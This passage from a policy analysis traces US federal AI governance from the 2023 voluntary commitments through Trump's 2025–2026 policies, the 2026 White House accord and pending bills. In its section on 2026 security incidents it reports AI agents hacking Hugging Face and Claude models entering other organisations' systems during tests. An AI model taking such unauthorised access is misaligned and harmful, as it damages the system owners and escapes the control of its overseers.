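The bill came before the companies' commitments on intimate images, so the commitments did not prompt it, and they clearly did not prevent it from becoming law. The Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced it in June 2024, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 31 July, six weeks before the companies made their commitments. On the same day, the committee approved the three AI bills in the table that never reached a vote in the full Senate.

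The bill's subject differed from frontier AI in ways that probably affected its passage more than the commitments did. The victims were identifiable, and some were teenage girls who told Congress what classmates had done to them. Almost every state already prohibited sharing real intimate images without consent, so legislators were extending a familiar rule and did not have to decide how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Melania Trump campaigned for the bill. Civil-liberties groups warned that people could abuse the removal process to censor lawful material, but the House passed the bill 409 to 2.

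The law also placed little burden on AI developers. Its duties fall on people who publish images and on platforms that host them, while the companies' promises had dealt largely with how they trained their models. Meta and Snap, which run such platforms, supported it. Developers had no reason to make promises to avoid a law that would barely affect them, so the case is a poor test of what happens when a law would heavily burden the companies making the promises.

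### What is missing without a comparison case

Judging whether the commitments took the place of legislation requires knowing what the same Congress, under the same lobbying and public alarm about AI, would have done without them. The closest available comparisons are how Congress handled privacy and intimate images, but each issue differs from frontier AI in too many other ways. Comparing Congress before and after the commitments does not help much either, because the first companies signed only 66 days after Altman asked senators for a licensing agency, which was too soon to see how far that idea would have gone on its own.

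The available evidence is enough to reject the claim that the commitments stopped a general AI law that was about to pass, because no such bill was close to passing. It does not rule out a smaller effect. A senator may have given AI a lower priority because the companies seemed to have the immediate risks under control, or a drafter may have started from the companies' list and asked for less. Voting records would not show either effect. Private company memos about the purpose of signing, or testimony from congressional staff about why they set a proposal aside, would be much stronger evidence, but no such record is known to be public.

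## How federal policy changed after January 2025

Biden's officials had described the 2023 commitments as a temporary measure until a law was passed. President Trump, who returned to office on 20 January 2025, did not want such a law. During his first year he cancelled Biden's reporting requirements for developers of the largest models and tried to stop states from imposing their own requirements. In September 2026, after AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems, he also turned to voluntary commitments.

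### The end of Biden's order and the case against regulation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day, along with dozens of Biden's other directives. Developers of the largest models no longer had to report their training plans and test results to the government. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make those reports quarterly but had not finalized it, so the new administration did not have to go through the slow process of repealing it.

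Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He declared a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan to achieve it. He also ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The order created no duties for AI companies and did not mention the 2023 commitments.

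At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also argued that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, officials should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Some of Microsoft's smaller competitors had similarly suspected that licensing would benefit Microsoft when it endorsed the idea in 2023. A year after Vance's speech, at a summit in New Delhi, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said he favoured regulating AI sector by sector, MeriTalk reported. The summit's declaration stressed "industry-led voluntary measures".

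Biden's order itself placed little burden on AI developers, since it required little more than reports. The Trump administration's better argument was about what might have followed. The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) said that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". Officials who gain expertise and regularly receive company reports may well ask for stronger powers, and Biden's chief of staff had said openly that he wanted them. Whether that was a reason to revoke the order depends on whether one thinks those powers were needed.

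### The renamed institute and the AI Action Plan

On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone.

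The institute kept much of its task under its new name, CAISI. It would remain the companies' main government contact for testing and could still sign voluntary agreements with them. Lutnick told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as AI help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to resist what he considered unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology.

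The testing agreements of August 2024 outlasted the executive order, probably because they imposed no legal duties that the president might have wanted to lift. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described work with CAISI in which government testers had found weaknesses in their systems and the companies had fixed them.

The administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, mostly set out tasks for federal agencies. Agencies were to find and remove rules that held back AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding whether to give it AI-related funding. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk management framework. To address severe risks, the plan called for CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for threats to national security, and it recommended more research on how to interpret and control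 AI systems, but it proposed no new safety duties for the companies that build them.

### Attempts to stop state AI laws

Congress had not passed a general AI law, so the states were the most likely source of binding regulation. The industry's allies therefore turned to federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

On 22 May 2025 the House passed, by a single vote, a large tax and spending bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The bill did not replace those laws with federal rules. If the ban had become law, voluntary promises would have been the main restraint on frontier developers until 2035, apart from older laws such as those on fraud and civil rights.

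Dario Amodei of Anthropic, one of the companies that had made voluntary commitments, argued in June that a ten-year ban on state AI laws was too blunt for a technology changing so quickly. Without a federal plan, he said, the country would have neither state laws nor a national policy. He proposed a federal transparency standard that would require frontier developers to publish their policies for testing models and reducing risks.

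The ban also divided Republicans. Seventeen Republican governors opposed it, as did 40 state attorneys general from both parties. Senate rules restrict budget bills to fiscal matters, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a funding condition. States would have had to pause their AI laws to get a share of a new $500 million fund. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, whose state law protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version and then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision.

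The margin of that vote exaggerates the opposition to the ban. Once the deal with Blackburn had collapsed, supporters had little reason to back a measure that was going to lose, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. But they could not find a majority for preempting state laws without federal rules to replace them. That autumn, Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, then gave up.

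Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. He argued that 50 different sets of rules would be hard for companies to follow, especially start-ups, and that some states were pushing companies to build ideological bias into their models. He cited a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination as an example of such pressure.

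A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump used indirect methods:

- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of state laws that it considered onerous, and states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting standard that would override state ones.
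- The FTC was to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI systems to alter truthful answers.
- Trump's advisers were to draft a preemption bill for Congress, leaving alone state laws on subjects such as child safety and the state's own use of AI.

California's SB 53 and other state laws stayed in force unless a court blocked them or a legislature changed them. The order could still discourage a state from passing a new law, since the state might have to defend it in court and could lose federal money.

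### What happened to the 2023 commitments

Trump could not revoke the 2023 commitments as he had revoked Biden's order, because only the companies could withdraw their own promises. The commitments still applied by their own terms because no federal regulation had replaced them. Trump could have announced that the government no longer expected companies to comply, but he did not.

The commitments lost their sponsor when the administration changed in January 2025. The White House removed Biden's announcements from its website, as it does with every outgoing president's material, and the National Archives kept copies. No company is known to have signed after Apple. Nobody in the new administration took over asking the signatories about their progress, which the Biden administration had done little of.

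In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed the voluntary AI commitments from the transparency section of its website. After press reports, Anthropic said that it remained committed to them and that the site still described the relevant work. It said it would add a section showing where its progress matched the commitments.

Publicity was the main thing holding companies to the commitments, so the removal mattered even though it withdrew no promise and Anthropic may have been tidying its website, as its reply implied. Journalists have more trouble checking a promise that a company no longer displays, and the FTC would find it harder to argue that consumers had relied on it. The episode also shows how easily a signatory could let the commitments lapse, since the change might have gone unnoticed if one small group had not been watching the page.

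In its March 2025 proposals for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI suggested that companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government should be protected from state laws on the security of frontier models. This exchange was more explicit than anything in the 2023 commitments, in which the White House never offered the companies relief from regulation. In August 2025, OpenAI similarly suggested that California accept a federal safety agreement as compliance with the state's own law.

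In June 2026, OpenAI wrote in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that many building blocks of a safety framework already existed, and that frontier developers had "already adopted White House voluntary commitments". It probably meant the 2023 commitments, since the 2026 accord came almost four months later. OpenAI was asking for federal legislation, so it presented the commitments as a foundation for a law. Two years earlier, it had cited them while opposing legislation in California.

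None of the sixteen signatories is known to have formally renounced the commitments, but some treated them loosely in 2025, publishing safety reports late or not at all.

### The security incidents of 2026

The administration's approach came under pressure in the summer of 2026, when AI companies disclosed that their models had attacked real computer systems. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), by early August OpenAI was explaining how the agents had coordinated, and other hacks by AI agents were becoming public.

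Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, recounted that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta also disclosed a testing incident.

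In the 2023 commitments, the companies promised to test how well their models could exploit weaknesses in computer systems. This testing was meant to find failures like these, but here the tests themselves caused the harm. The commitments include no provision on how to run such tests safely and do not require companies to report accidents. The companies disclosed these incidents, but neither the commitments nor any general federal AI law set a deadline for doing so.

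The New York Times later reported that OpenAI's staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that emails seen by the newspaper showed executives asking for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. If this account is right, some OpenAI staff recognised the danger but lacked the authority to act on it, even though the company had promised in 2023 to empower its safety teams.

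OpenAI also faced a class-action lawsuit over the attack. The plaintiffs argued that the company had violated California's law against computer intrusion and that the agents' autonomy did not excuse it. Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, warned investors in its prospectus about "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

### Appeals from the industry

Some of the pressure for government action came from inside the AI companies. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to help create international tools for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape it. In September Amodei publicly called for a slower pace of development.

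The administration had already tried a voluntary approach on 4 August, when a White House meeting between officials and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies produced a new voluntary framework for frontier models. The government kept the text private, and Nolan reported that smaller AI laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. The 2023 commitments had at least been public, so anyone could compare a company's conduct with its promises.

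Congress was not ready to respond either. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and that Trump still opposed regulation. The Associated Press wrote in PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) that the industry's warnings were running into "political intransigence in Washington". On 16 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House wrote to their leaders asking for urgent legislation. They called the recent incidents "warning shots" and pointed out that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan bills, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

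Several company leaders were asking for government action and the president was refusing it, so this situation is closer to the case Lyon described, in which political opposition has already ruled out anything stronger than a voluntary programme. It does not look much like forestalling. The executives' appeals should not be given too much weight, though, because companies can ask for regulation in general while lobbying against particular bills, and OpenAI partly designed the federal framework it wanted.

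### The accord of 29 September 2026

Trump invited the industry's leaders to lunch at the White House on 29 September. Six of them signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with him: Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Trump also called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That day he ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

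All of the six companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Amodei and Brockman had stood beside Biden in July 2023. The other eleven signatories of 2023, including Microsoft, did not sign the accord. Amazon did not sign either, although its founder, Jeff Bezos, was at the lunch.

The accord has one page of text and one of signatures. The companies state that each is "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and commit to four layers of controls. The fullest quotations from the accord are in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

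1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The text mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also prevent its models from hacking or otherwise getting into computer systems "in unintended ways".
2. **An internal review team.** The company empowers a team to check that the controls are working and that someone fixes any problems.
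3. **An outside auditor.** The company partners with an independent auditor or evaluator, which makes its own assessment of whether the controls are working.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensure that the company deals with the problems they find.

This structure resembles the way large companies check their accounts, with staff who keep the books, internal auditors, an outside firm and an audit committee. The model is sensible because each layer can catch mistakes the previous one missed. At OpenAI, for instance, a worried security team could have taken its concerns past the executives to independent directors. But financial audits work partly because the law requires them, auditors have shared standards to apply, and executives can go to prison for lying in the accounts. The accord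 has no equivalent requirements, standards or penalties. The companies agreed only to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

The table compares the accord with the 2023 commitments.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Sixteen companies, including chip designers and software firms | Six companies, and President Trump |
| Scope | Eight promises, from red-teaming to watermarking and research on bias; testing and reporting applied only to public releases | Controls on frontier models during training and deployment |
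| Specificity | Five kinds of risk to test for; no deadlines or measures of success | Three areas of risk, plus unintended hacking; each layer described in about a sentence |
| Outside checks | Independent experts help to test models | An independent auditor or evaluator checks the company's controls |
| Disclosure | A public report on each significant new model; work towards sharing information with governments | Reports go to a committee of the board; none of the four layers involves publication |
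| Penalties | None | None |
| Reference to future law | Promises last until regulations on substantially the same issues take effect | "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" |

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments. It covers models during training, so a company cannot avoid its promises by keeping a powerful model for internal use. It also assigns specific people to check compliance, whereas the earlier commitments did not specify who inside a company was responsible for keeping them.

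The accord is weaker on disclosure than the 2023 commitments, under which outsiders could at least look for a published report and complain if it was missing. Under the accord, an auditor could find that a company's controls had failed and report this only to the board, and the public would never know. The company also chooses its own auditor. Anyone who tried to repeat Wang and colleagues' scoring exercise on the accord would have very little to score unless the companies published more than they had promised. The four layers also omit watermarking, the security of model weights, rewards for reporting flaws, and bias.

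The accord's reference to future law is also less definite than the 2023 text's. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called the reference vague but noted that it left open the possibility of a tougher federal regime.

### Trump's reasons and the reactions to the accord

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. When a reporter asked why he trusted technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people," according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He also gave a more practical reason, quoted by Duball: the models are so complex that it is very hard for an outsider to examine them. This argument has some merit, since government testers depend on the developers' help. But the accord itself relies on outside evaluators, so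 the signatories evidently think outsiders can do useful work.

Trump said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misused AI. Duball pointed out that he left out the FTC, which was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord does not protect its signatories from the FTC. A company that falsely told customers it had passed an independent audit could face a deception case, as it could over the 2023 promises.

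David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, was the accord's most enthusiastic supporter. He wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, and Basu thought Sacks was acting as if the work were finished. The signatories Zuckerberg and Amodei were more cautious, and both described the accord as a start. Amodei said that ways of dealing with AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion.

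The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, partly approved of the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) described it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and called it "in many ways a positive step", but warned that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Opponents of detailed regulation have obvious reasons to like an arrangement that makes companies check themselves without creating a new agency and that can adapt more quickly than a statute.

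Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, rejected this approach. He argued that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks, because the public suffers the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions. The race is a serious problem for any voluntary scheme because a careful company that delays a model after a bad audit may lose customers to a competitor that does not delay, and the accord gives the careful company no protection. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) argues more generally that voluntary measures were never meant to be permanent, and that treating them as permanent could produce "a decade of voluntary commitments" without enforceable accountability.

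### Senator Warner's bill and Senator Cruz's objection

On the day of the lunch, Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a binding alternative, a bill creating an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department. The board would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to write safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

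The bill would have supplied much of what the accord lacks. It would have had a public body examine the models, rather than an evaluator chosen by the company, and given companies a deadline for reporting incidents like the Hugging Face attack to the government.

Warner said he had made the bill "as pared down as possible" and that every senator he had spoken to thought Congress needed to act. He argued that if Congress failed on safety, it might not get the chance to deal with jobs, liability and national security. Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii and a co-sponsor, questioned whether companies preparing for some of the largest share offerings in history would put safety ahead of their share price. Andy Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey, also spoke in favour of the bill.

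Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill without a vote only if no senator objects, so his objection blocked the bill. He said the bill would give too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal standard to address the "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws. He did not want Congress to legislate hastily or without both parties, and he described AI as an economic and ideological race with China.

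Cruz had a fair point about haste, since the bill did not yet have a number and senators would have been creating a new regulator without a committee vote or a debate. Warner must have expected an objection, and he may have made the request partly to make Republicans block the bill in public. The episode does not show how a majority of the Senate would have voted.

The timing does not support the conclusion that the accord killed the bill. Cruz had been negotiating a separate bill on catastrophic risks with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Early on the morning of the lunch, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that those talks had stalled and that the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz told the reporters that the two parties did not yet agree on the bill and that he was "frustrated by that". His reported reasons for blocking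 Warner did not include the companies' promises.

The accord had a clearer effect on the argument in the House. When reporters asked Speaker Mike Johnson about regulation after the lunch, he praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review. He promised that Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to a bill. He also said that technological change had made earlier legislative proposals from the House's AI task force obsolete. Business groups had used voluntary promises in the same way against California's SB 1047 in 2024, but Johnson largely controls which bills reach the House floor. His remarks show that the accord was useful to an opponent of regulation, though he may have opposed legislation without it.

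Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, saw the accord as a possible first draft of a law. He suggested finding out what "self-imposed regs" the companies thought they could operate under, perhaps with some form of certification, and using that to inform legislation. Biden's officials had also described voluntary commitments as a bridge to legislation. This approach risks letting companies set the terms of their own regulation, a danger that people described to Wei and colleagues in 2024.

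### Federal bills in December 2026

Congress had still not passed a general AI law by early December 2026, but it was considering more serious proposals than in 2023, several with support from both parties. The table draws on Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026); Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026); Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026); Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026); Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*; and Roll Call's report on Warner's bill.

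| Proposal | Main provisions | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | A broad federal framework, with a three-year preemption of state laws | Draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July) | Risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers; uniform national standards | Introduced in the House with support from both parties |
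| Senate negotiators' draft (September) | A duty of care for AI companies, power to block unsafe models, and preemption of state laws | Draft |
| AI Safety Board bill (September) | Enforceable standards, and access to models 45 days before release | Blocked by Cruz's objection |
| Senate Democratic framework (October) | Measures against catastrophic risks | Published by the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee |
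| House liability proposal (October) | Easier lawsuits against developers for people harmed by AI | Draft by a House Democrat |

Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, also called for mandatory pre-release testing of models on national security grounds, and said he would introduce a bill on AI companies' liability. Support for binding rules therefore no longer came only from Democrats.

The FRONTIER Act is the closest of these bills to what companies have already promised. Its sponsors took it from the broader Great American AI Act, which an AI safety group had criticised for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Its independent audits resemble the third layer of the accord, and the model cards it would require resemble the public reports of the 2023 commitments. If it passed, it would be some evidence that voluntary promises can prepare the way for a federal law. SB 53 and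 other state laws weaken that evidence, because they had already made similar practices compulsory and may have done more than the commitments to give Congress a model. In the month the Great American AI Act appeared, OpenAI was promoting what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

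Preemption has also become part of the bargain since 2023. Companies that face laws in several states have a reason to accept a federal law that replaces them. State laws therefore create some of the regulatory threat that Congress does not. The proposed 2025 moratorium on state laws would have removed that threat, leaving companies little reason to accept federal rules. Some 2026 proposals would replace state laws with federal duties, and the main disagreement is over how demanding those duties should be.

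The existing Congress had little time left to act on AI. In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the election was essentially gone. Just before the Senate left to campaign, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) found that the only AI measure with a plausible chance was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. Cruz had said his committee could take up a safety bill only in the session between the election and the new year. Any bill not enacted before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

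Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November (Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). Their committee chairs will be able to schedule hearings and votes from January, so Cruz will no longer decide what the Commerce Committee considers. But Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including many Republicans. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues that this creates an opening for a light-touch law that addresses the main concerns and that Trump might sign. Supporters of Warner's approach would have to decide whether to accept such a law, particularly if it also cancelled stronger state rules.
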